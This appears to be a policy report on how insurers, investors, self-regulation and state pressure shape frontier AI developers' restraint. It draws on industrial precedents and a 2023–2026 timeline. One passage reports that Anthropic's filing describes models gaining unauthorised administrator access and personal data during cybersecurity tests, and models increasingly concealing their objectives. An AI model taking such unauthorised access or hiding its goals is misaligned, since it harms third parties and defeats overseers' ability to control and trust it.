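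Insurance policies that don't mention AI may cover it by accident. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents could be in such policies (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Accidental cover is probably the worst arrangement for safety, because the customer may expect its insurer to pay, but the insurer hasn't inspected anything or charged for the risk.

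A blanket exclusion ends that moral hazard, because the customer has to pay for its own accidents. But it applies equally to careful and careless companies, so no company can regain cover by running better tests. An exclusion may therefore slow the adoption of AI without making the AI that people use safer.

Specialist insurers come closer to regulating AI. Munich Re pays out if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard, so it has to examine the system first. AIUC covers customers for up to $50 million if they meet AIUC-1, its own safety standard for AI agents. Outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. AIUC's founders include an early Anthropic employee and a former executive of the evaluator METR, according to Fortune (2025). AIUC has some reason to be strict because it pays when a certified customer causes an insured loss, but it also loses a sale whenever it turns a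 customer away.

These policies are too small to affect catastrophic risk much. An insurer would expect to pay just $50,000 a year on a $50 million policy for the imagined catastrophe. CSIS notes that Abraham and another law professor, Catherine Sharkey, think fears that AI is uninsurable are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. But a market that took 20 years to mature would come too late to influence how developers handle the next few generations of models.

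### Cover for the frontier developers

OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, though Semafor notes that the amount was disputed. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and that its insurance did not cover the full amount. A $300 million policy would have covered only a fifth of that settlement.

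Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

Both companies have reportedly explored setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive can set money aside for future claims, but it gives outsiders a reason to inspect the developer only if it passes some of the risk to other insurers. Trout would not let developers satisfy an insurance requirement with a captive alone.

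Developers also pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard contract limits its liability to a business customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A hospital that uses a faulty model may have to rely on its own insurer, which can inspect the hospital but not the model. That insurer could still put some pressure on developers by charging hospitals less if they use externally audited models.

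### Liability law and the nuclear precedent

A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, so its interest in safety depends on the law. Suppose a developer's models cause $100 million of harm a year. If courts hold the developer liable for 60% of that harm, its insurer faces $60 million in claims and has good reason to demand changes. If Congress gives developers immunity, the insurer owes nothing, even if the developer is careless.

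Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, conclude that insurers can't price AI risk until governments set clear liability standards. (Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI and sponsored the CSIS report.) This makes insurance partly dependent on the state, but it doesn't fully support the dependence claim. Ordinary negligence law already applies to AI developers, and courts can enforce it even if legislators ignore AI. Insurers could therefore press developers hard in a country with no AI statute and no threat of one, if victims could sue successfully.

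For the largest risks, the precedent involves much more state action. Private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at a price utilities could afford, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the act, each operator must now buy about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute to a shared fund, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides how to compensate any remaining victims.

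CSIS prefers this model to a simple government guarantee because the industry loses its own money first. It cites a proposal from AIUC and its co-authors for an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and a shared fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

The shared fund gives developers a reason to care about each other's safety, but it reduces how much each one saves by improving its own. If five developers contribute equally to a $20 billion fund, and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing an accident that uses it up, every developer pays $4 billion per accident. A developer's expected cost is then $20 million a year, of which $16 million comes from the other four's accidents, and halving its own risk would save it $2 million a year. If each developer paid only for its own accidents, its expected cost would still be $20 million a year, but halving its risk would save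 it $10 million. A shared fund therefore works best if members can inspect each other or charge the riskiest member more.

A nuclear reactor accident happens in one place, whereas a fault in a popular AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once, as CSIS points out, so a law would have to define carefully which losses count as one accident. But there are even fewer frontier developers than reactor operators, which makes it practical to insure them as a group. Trout suggests requiring insurance for catastrophic risks only and encouraging a single specialist insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. Under Price-Anderson, private insurers and operators have a financial stake in safety because Congress required it.

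### What investors can do

Investors have several ways to influence a developer:

- An investor with a board seat can question the chief executive and vote to replace them.
- Shareholders can vote on directors and on proposals, such as a request for a report on AI risks.
- A lender can attach terms to its money, for example by demanding early repayment if the developer releases a model without an outside audit.
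- Investors in public companies can use the information that securities law requires those companies to disclose, and can sue over misleading statements.
- Shareholders can sell, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money or pay staff in shares.

Shareholder votes do little to restrain a company when its founder controls it. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a safety proposal and three-quarters of the remaining votes support it, the proposal gets only 30% and fails. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as do Google's founders at its parent company, Alphabet. Proposals can also fail at companies without a controlling founder. At Apple, a request for a report on its use of AI failed in 2024 with more than a third of the vote. In 2025, shareholders at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta voted down requests for reports on how the companies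 use data in AI. Most such proposals would not be binding even if they passed, and a report on data use would not itself limit dangerous models.

An investor who refuses to fund a developer gives up potential profit, often without harming the developer. If one fund turns down a $1 billion share sale and another takes its place, the developer still gets the money and the first fund misses the profit. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic could therefore ignore many refusals.

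A fund that owns a slice of the whole economy might oppose restraint even though a catastrophe would damage its other holdings. Suppose it owns 5% of every company, including a developer that would lose $5 billion by delaying a model. The delay would cost the fund $250 million. A $1 trillion catastrophe that fell entirely on companies it owns would cost it $50 billion, so it should support the delay only if that lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least half a percentage point. That is five times the total yearly risk in the earlier example, so a fund that accepted that estimate would probably oppose the delay. A fund that expected a 2% risk might reasonably support it, so even diversified investors could disagree strongly about the same delay.

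### How Anthropic and OpenAI limit their shareholders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes an unusual governance structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so ordinary public shareholders can't outvote them. Most holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are strategic business partners.

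Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trust would control the company only after enough founders had left. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good corporate governance body than one focused on AI safety.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. The foundation owned about 26% of the company at that point, slightly less than Microsoft, so its control comes from special rights rather than the size of its stake. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model. However, nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, which made the foundation a stronger check on outside investors than on OpenAI's own leadership. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also negotiated safety conditions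 before they let the restructuring proceed, so government helped shape this private check.

Both structures protect the company from shareholders who want it to slow down as well as from those who want it to move faster. If Anthropic's public investors became alarmed about its next model and proposed a delay, the founders could reject it as easily as a demand for higher profits.

### What Anthropic told investors

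*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spends about 94 pages of its filing on risks. The company warns that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity. It also discloses that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Because models are getting better at concealing their objectives, Anthropic expects it may become less able to measure their alignment.

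Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the filing also describes how four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

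These disclosures help outsiders, but they don't limit what Anthropic can do. A company can warn investors about a danger partly to protect itself from lawsuits if the danger occurs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it may delay or withhold a model for safety reasons, and that this could hurt its competitive position. That warning makes it harder for a shareholder to complain later that a delay was unexpected. Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down both the danger and the costs that Anthropic would accept for safety.

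### Whether investors have pressed for restraint or speed

On balance, investors have probably pushed for speed. They have given developers enormous sums to build larger models, and the agreements developers sign to spend that money can be hard to escape. Mills reports that Anthropic has about $750 billion in computing commitments, some of which require minimum payments regardless of demand. That equals about 11 years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, though revenue grew 45% in that quarter alone, so Anthropic presumably doesn't expect to need that long. A long pause would reduce sales growth while many of these payments were still due.

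The clearest example of investors using their influence is Sam Altman's return to OpenAI. In November 2023, the company's nonprofit board dismissed him as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid. Investors had no vote on the decision, but they pressed for his return, Microsoft offered him a job, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. He was reinstated within five days. The dispute was not simply about safety, and the employees may have mattered more than the investors, but it showed that investors can sometimes get the outcome they want without formal control.

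The evidence that investors encourage restraint is weaker. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a fairly high score in its assessment of the company's share offering, so some investors may see a public-benefit structure as an advantage. Five weeks after filing its prospectus, Anthropic also announced a delay to its next training run, so the planned offering didn't stop it from making that announcement. But neither example shows that investors asked for a delay, and one news report linked Anthropic's short waiting period for new models to investor pressure to keep pace.

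Investors' attitudes could still change without any new law. If a model caused an accident that wiped out much of its developer's value, shareholders in other developers would have reason to ask whether the same could happen to their companies.

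## Why self-regulation may follow the state: theory and evidence from older industries

Insurers and investors have so far given frontier developers only modest reasons to hold back, so governments may be responsible for most of the voluntary restraint that exists. Older industries offer a way to test this, because researchers have measured what changed when chemical companies, nuclear operators and factories promised to regulate themselves. The results mostly support the claim that self-regulation depends on the state, with an important exception for harms that cost the companies themselves money.

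### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists call the state's background influence on self-regulation the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the power of legislatures and executives to impose decisions. Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe the usual mechanism in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*. Legislators threaten to pass an unwelcome law unless companies change their behaviour, and companies respond according to how likely they think the law is to pass and what it would contain.

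The strongest form of the dependence claim is that self-regulation needs the state both to start and to keep working. Börzel (2010) argues in *Governance with/out Government* that companies have no duty to serve the public, so they may accept a costly agreement only to avoid a law they would like even less. Once they have agreed, each company is tempted to cheat, and industry associations rarely have penalties strong enough to stop it.

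Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found that the threat of legislation had two effects in the European paper and PVC industries. According to Héritier and Lehmkuhl, it prompted the industries to regulate themselves. The industries also needed at least a weak threat to keep their promises, because monitoring by campaign groups was not enough.

States can also take over or end private governance. Daugirdas's *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* gives the example of the International Accounting Standards Board, which accountants' associations from ten countries set up. More than a hundred countries had adopted its standards by 2010, but critics objected that it mainly represented commercial interests, and states added a public monitoring board.

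However, the state's power to end self-regulation doesn't explain why companies practise it. State pressure can also work against restraint, as when the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for limiting how its AI could be used. The claim that self-regulation depends on state pressure is therefore plausible only for pressure that favours restraint.

### When a threat is enough

Economists have modelled the same idea. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli describe a regulator and a polluter who negotiate an agreement, knowing that the legislature may impose a law if they fail to agree. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett describe companies that act first, cutting pollution just enough to discourage citizens from campaigning for a law.

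In a simplified version of these models, a company adopts a voluntary programme if

c − b < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here c is the programme's cost, and b is its private benefit, which is what the company would gain from it even if no law were expected. This includes fewer accidents, more loyal customers and a founder's relief at not building something frightening. The chance of a law is p₀ without the programme and p₁ with it, and L is what the law would cost the company. The model assumes that the programme doesn't make a later law any cheaper to obey.

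Suppose the law would cost a company 100, the programme costs 30, and the programme has no private benefit. If the programme cuts the chance of a law from 60% to 20%, it saves the company 40 in expected costs from the law, so the company adopts it. If the threat of a law has already fallen, and the programme only cuts the chance from 20% to 5%, it saves 15 and the company doesn't adopt it. But with a private benefit of 20, the programme's net cost is only 10, so the company adopts it even then.

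The table shows how much the company gains or loses by adopting the programme.

| Threat of a law | No private benefit | Private benefit of 20 | Private benefit of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious (programme cuts it from 60% to 20%) | +10 | +30 | +45 |
| Weak (programme cuts it from 20% to 5%) | −15 | +5 | +20 |
| None | −30 | −10 | +5 |

With no private benefit, the company's conduct follows the state, as the dependence claim predicts. With a benefit of 20, the company needs only a little pressure to adopt the programme, but would drop it if the threat disappeared. With a benefit of 35, it adopts the programme whatever the state does.

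A separate axis for private governance would measure this private benefit, which could change even if the threat of a law did not. For example, an accident that frightened customers could raise the benefit. Some of the benefit may still come from the state, since a company that avoids accidents also avoids lawsuits.

The model also implies that more state pressure doesn't always produce more self-regulation, because the company's incentive depends on how far it can reduce the chance of a law. If a law is 95% likely and the programme would only bring that down to 90%, the company saves only 5 in expected costs and might as well wait. It could still start early if the work counted towards compliance. If spending 30 now cut the law's cost to 70, the expected total would be 30 + 0.9 × 70 = 93, against 95 for waiting. Börzel similarly thinks self-regulation needs a medium threat, strong enough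 to make companies act but not so strong that the government has no use for their cooperation.

A threat works less well on a whole industry than on a single company. Suppose five companies face the serious threat, and each one that joins a programme cuts the chance of a law by 8 percentage points. If all five join, each pays 30 and saves 40. But a company that joins saves itself only 8 by doing so, which is less than the 30 it pays, so each would rather stay out and let the others join. The industry needs a way to punish companies that stay out or cheat, or a private benefit large enough to make joining worthwhile.

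Even a successful threat may produce a weak programme. A company facing a 60% chance of a law that costs 100 would accept an agreement costing up to 60 if it ruled the law out. The regulator could demand most of that if it had the stronger bargaining position, but otherwise the company could offer much less. Segerson and Miceli conclude that voluntary agreements can be good or bad for the environment, depending partly on bargaining power and the strength of the threat.

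Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on toxic emissions in the US. They used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation and found that a greater threat led companies to cut emissions more. This supports the dependence claim, but places with many conservationists probably also have more customers and neighbours who dislike pollution, which would raise the private benefit of cutting it.

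### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is one of the best-studied cases of self-regulation. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it.

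The programme had more than 100 management practices but didn't say how far companies had to cut pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association expelled nobody for falling short during the programme's first decade.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used emissions reports that 3,606 facilities had filed with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

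The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their sector. Their emissions did not improve faster than those of non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude that they found no benefit than that the programme did harm.

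Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members improved at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by shifting outside pressure onto companies that hadn't joined.

Companies may also have joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relied on pressures at a company's other plants. For example, strict local rules in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. They still found no improvement among members compared with similar plants outside the programme.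 In several analyses, membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7 to 9%, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's average progress.

From 2005, members had to get certificates from outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers 821 plants and reports no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covers 1,136 facilities and reports no significant effect on accidents. These results are a reason to doubt that outside audits alone will make AI developers careful, though they don't prove that the auditors achieved nothing.

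Before certification began, Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership made accidents less likely. The same association ran the same programme under the same government, so general state pressure can't easily explain why members improved on accidents but not on pollution.

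Private benefit can explain why self-regulation might work better on accidents than on toxic emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the cost of accidents to the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas people downwind bear most of the harm from toxic emissions. The comparison isn't a perfect test, because different government agencies regulated accidents and emissions, and they may have pressed members of the industry's program harder on one than the other.

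AI developers will similarly probably need less pressure from the state to prevent failures that damage their own systems than to stop customers from using a model to harm other people. A frontier safety policy covers both risks, so a planner who sees how well a developer handles the first could misjudge how well it handles the second.

A company can also benefit from joining a programme without becoming more careful. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members could have enjoyed this protection without cutting their emissions. A private governance axis should count only the benefits that depend on real restraint.

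### Inspectors and regulators

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects its members' plants and presses them to improve. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

King and Lenox, who discuss Rees's work, point to several ways the nuclear industry differed from Responsible Care. It had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. It also had a powerful public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission an assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

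This supports the dependence claim, since the institute's warnings carried more weight because a regulator could act on them. But operators also had their own reason to worry about each other, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Three Mile Island increased both that fear and the threat of tougher rules, so we can't tell from the timing which one led operators to set up the institute.

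Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few leading companies, but they compete fiercely. American developers also don't face a federal regulator with the routine power to shut down a dangerous model. An AI industry body that copied the nuclear institute's inspections would still lack much of what made those inspections effective.

The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them.

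*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studied whether commitments to self-regulate led to better conduct at facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

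State pressure can therefore make self-regulation more or less sincere, depending on the form the pressure takes. Frequent inspections make it harder for a company to neglect its promises, but a company that signs up mainly to escape punishment may do as little as possible. For AI, this suggests that a safety policy adopted under an explicit threat may be less reliable than one a developer chose earlier. The finding about poor compliers is worrying for risks such as deliberate misuse, where the least careful developer matters most. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

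### What could replace the state's threat

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says that effective programmes discipline their members through either the threat of regulation or pressure from non-governmental organisations, so the pressure doesn't have to come from a state.

Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, go further and argue that governance can work without a strong shadow of hierarchy. They study states too weak to make or enforce rules. These states most need companies and charities to fill the gap but have the least power to make them do it. In her 2010 paper, Börzel describes four things that might replace the state's threat.

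Companies may step in because nobody else will, which Börzel calls the shadow of anarchy. Multinationals in South Africa invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS because they needed healthy workers and the government wasn't protecting them. The AI industry has a modest equivalent in the Frontier Model Forum, whose members warn each other about attacks. But companies with this motive tend to look after themselves first. Börzel notes that HIV prevention and treatment may reach only employees and their families, and AI developers likewise have more reason to warn other members than to protect the public.

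When a firm's own government doesn't threaten to regulate, a foreign government can supply that threat, creating an external "shadow of hierarchy." This foreign pressure is already strong for AI because the EU's AI Act applies to American developers that sell models in Europe, but it is still pressure from a state.

Customers can also push companies to restrain themselves, especially companies with well-known brands. Campaign groups can embarrass such a company in front of its customers, and some companies then demand higher standards from their suppliers. For AI, customer pressure probably works best on harms that customers notice and suffer themselves, such as leaked data or unreliable answers.

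The last substitute is pressure from a community. South African mining companies press each other to behave well, because one company's misconduct can lower share prices across the sector. The closest AI equivalent is the small community of researchers who can move between developers and may refuse to work for a careless one. This pressure can also favour speed or loyalty to a leader, as when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman.

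AI companies therefore face pressure from customers and researchers that doesn't depend on new laws. A separate axis could measure this pressure, although the pressure seems weakest for catastrophic misuse, where most of the victims would be neither customers nor employees.

Lessons from weak states are also hard to apply to AI. A mining company in a failed state can be fairly sure that no local regulator will appear. The US and China have powerful governments that could regulate developers quickly if they chose to, so developers always face some threat of regulation. But a government with few AI experts may struggle to write a sensible law, which makes its threats less credible.

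Börzel's *How Much Statehood Does It Take* (2012) adds that states support governance in more ways than by threatening new rules, and that effective and legitimate governance may need some statehood. For example, a developer's contract with an outside evaluator is worth much less without courts to enforce it. Börzel and Risse's *Governance Under Anarchy* traces success in weak states to fair and suitable institutions, governors people accept as legitimate, and trust among citizens. The planned standards authority for frontier AI would need people outside the industry to accept it, and its founders are rivals with good reasons to distrust each other.

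### When private rules weaken demand for public ones

Self-regulation can also make governments less likely to act. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

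In the threat model, this effect is the fall in the chance of a law from 60% to 20%. Without that fall, a company that gets no private benefit from the programme would have no reason to adopt it. So when the threat of a law leads to self-regulation, the law tends to become less likely.

Whether the company keeps the programme depends on how quickly the threat of a law can return. Suppose the chance of a law is 20% with the programme in place. If dropping the programme would immediately bring the chance back to 60%, the company keeps it. But legislators move on to other subjects, and campaigners may need years to regain their attention. If dropping the programme would raise the chance only to 35%, the company drops it, because it saves 30 and adds only 15 to its expected legal costs. Private restraint would then have helped to prevent a law and disappeared afterwards, leaving both private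 and state governance weak.

Another reason a low correlation between laws and private restraint can mislead is that the threat of laws increases self-regulation, which in turn reduces demand for laws.

The policy researcher Anton Leicht makes a related argument about AI in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch. He discusses SB-813, a California bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private regulator licensed by the state's attorney general. Developers would have reason to accept a private regulator only if ordinary liability remained frightening and unpredictable, so the scheme would discourage legislators from improving liability law. Officials would also have less reason to follow the technology closely or stay in touch with experts, and Leicht fears that the state's capacity would decline.

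Leicht doesn't reject private governance, but he wants governments to build their own expertise alongside it. His warning rests on argument rather than measurement, though it fits the model. A government that no longer understood AI could not credibly threaten to regulate it, and developers with little private benefit from restraint would then have less reason to regulate themselves.

Private governance can also strengthen the state. Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe private rules that limited government's role in some industries and prepared the way for it in others. The nuclear institute added to the regulator's knowledge by sharing its assessments. AI evaluators could do the same if their contracts allowed them to tell public officials what they found inside a company.

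## What the AI record from 2023 to 2026 shows about state pressure

The claim that private governance depends on state pressure can be tested more directly in frontier AI than in chemicals or nuclear power, because governments have changed their approach to AI several times in four years. If the claim is right, developers should have become more careful when pressure rose and less careful when it fell.

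| Date | State pressure | Industry conduct | Moved together? | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | Up: White House pledges and Biden's executive order | 15 companies sign; Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety policies | Yes | ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed officials and developers alike |
| January–April 2025 | Down: Trump revokes the order | Pledges stand; more companies publish frameworks; OpenAI adds an escape clause | Mostly not | An earlier international deadline, and EU law |
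| July 2025–August 2026 | Up: EU code, then enforcement | Most large American developers sign; Meta refuses | Mostly | The code largely asked for existing practices |
| September 2025–February 2026 | Up: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Companies publish compliance documents; Anthropic loosens its voluntary policy | Partly | Competition |
| February–May 2026 | Against restraint: the Pentagon demands "any lawful use" | Anthropic refuses; eight companies accept | Split | Companies' own values and customers |
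| April–June 2026 | Up: order on model testing, then export controls | Anthropic and OpenAI restrict powerful models before the order | Yes, but companies moved first | A jump in hacking ability |
| July–September 2026 | Down: draft order for an industry regulator stalls | Three developers plan a standards body anyway | No | Security incidents, and a White House request |
| September 2026 | Down: Trump dismisses AI risk | Leading developers call for a slower pace | No | Faster progress, and pressure from Congress |
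| November 2026 | Up: Democrats win Congress | Anthropic delays training; OpenAI proposes limits | Yes | Faster progress |

Pressure and conduct moved together fairly clearly in four of the nine episodes. The count means little on its own, because the episodes overlap and some are much more informative than others.

### Federal pressure before and after January 2025

In 2023, White House pledges, the first company safety policies and a presidential executive order were all issued within six months. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. This fits the dependence claim, and so does the wording of the pledges. As Wang and colleagues explain, companies said they intended to follow the pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force, so signatories were already expecting a law.

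President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reports that agencies had already finished much of its work. The companies' pledges remained in place. Anthropic removed them from its website in March, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them.

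Within weeks of the revocation, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published frontier safety frameworks. They had promised in Seoul to do so before the next AI summit, which took place in Paris that February. They kept those promises after the administration that had encouraged them left office, though publishing a document takes little effort. In April, OpenAI added the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model.

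It is hard to say whether companies became less careful overall. Wang and colleagues' scores stop at the end of 2024, three weeks before the revocation. The EU's AI Act had also been in force since August 2024, so pressure from the EU was growing when Trump's decision removed pressure from the US government.

### How company practices became law

California and the EU codified frontier safety policies at almost the same time, turning a voluntary industry practice into a legal duty. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied to the largest developers since January 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's mandatory rules. The European Commission could start enforcing those rules in August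 2026.

| Practice | Before these rules | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Several developers published one | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories write one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Developers usually published a model card | Large developers must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments | Signatories send the AI Office a safety report |
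| Outside evaluation | Some developers invited evaluators | Large developers must disclose how far they used outsiders | Signatories use independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | No common practice | Developers must report them to the state, usually within 15 days | Signatories report them to the AI Office, with deadlines that depend on the harm |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Sixteen companies promised this in Seoul | No duty to stop at a set level of risk | Signatories stop if the risk is unacceptable by criteria they define |

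Legislators mostly required companies to do what they were already doing and left them the hardest decision, when to stop. More ambitious attempts failed. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban and made the act similar to SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

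The law professor Stavros Gadinis sees this as evidence that influence runs from industry to the state. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that the AI Act copied, almost intact, the internal rules and reviews that companies had already built. His account fits the code of practice and SB 53 well, since both require documents that leading developers were already publishing. But his claim is too strong for the act as a whole, which the EU proposed in April 2021, more than two years before the first frontier safety policy. Gardhouse and colleagues trace the act's system of checks to older EU product-safety law.

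Codification therefore weakens the dependence claim as an explanation of where these practices came from, but it doesn't show that developers would have continued them without a law. The AI Safety Index found that companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the law affected at least the timing.

Codification also makes later voluntary conduct harder to identify, because once the law requires a framework, publishing one is no longer evidence that a developer chose to write it. Anthropic makes the distinction easier to see by keeping separate documents. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic says that its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, exists to meet SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go beyond the law. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of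 mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The threshold for AI that automates research appears only in the voluntary policy.

Anthropic loosened the voluntary policy in February 2026, two months after publishing the compliance one. The company attributed the change to competition. This fits poorly with the dependence claim, because legal pressure on Anthropic had just increased. But it is also a warning about private governance, since the company weakened a promise the law didn't cover while keeping the practices it required.

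The EU code also shows that companies respond differently to the same law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. All of them must still comply with the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the expertise to enforce the Act well, and the EU has postponed its separate rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Developers may therefore feel less pressure from the EU than its laws suggest.

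### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to remove limits on the use of its models. According to *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". Anthropic supported all lawful national-security uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says that current models are too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

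Anthropic's rivals were more flexible. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that by mid-February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. At the time, Anthropic's Claude was the only model on classified systems. According to the timeline in *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, xAI agreed on 23 February to "all lawful uses" of its model on classified systems. The next day, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to relax its limits.

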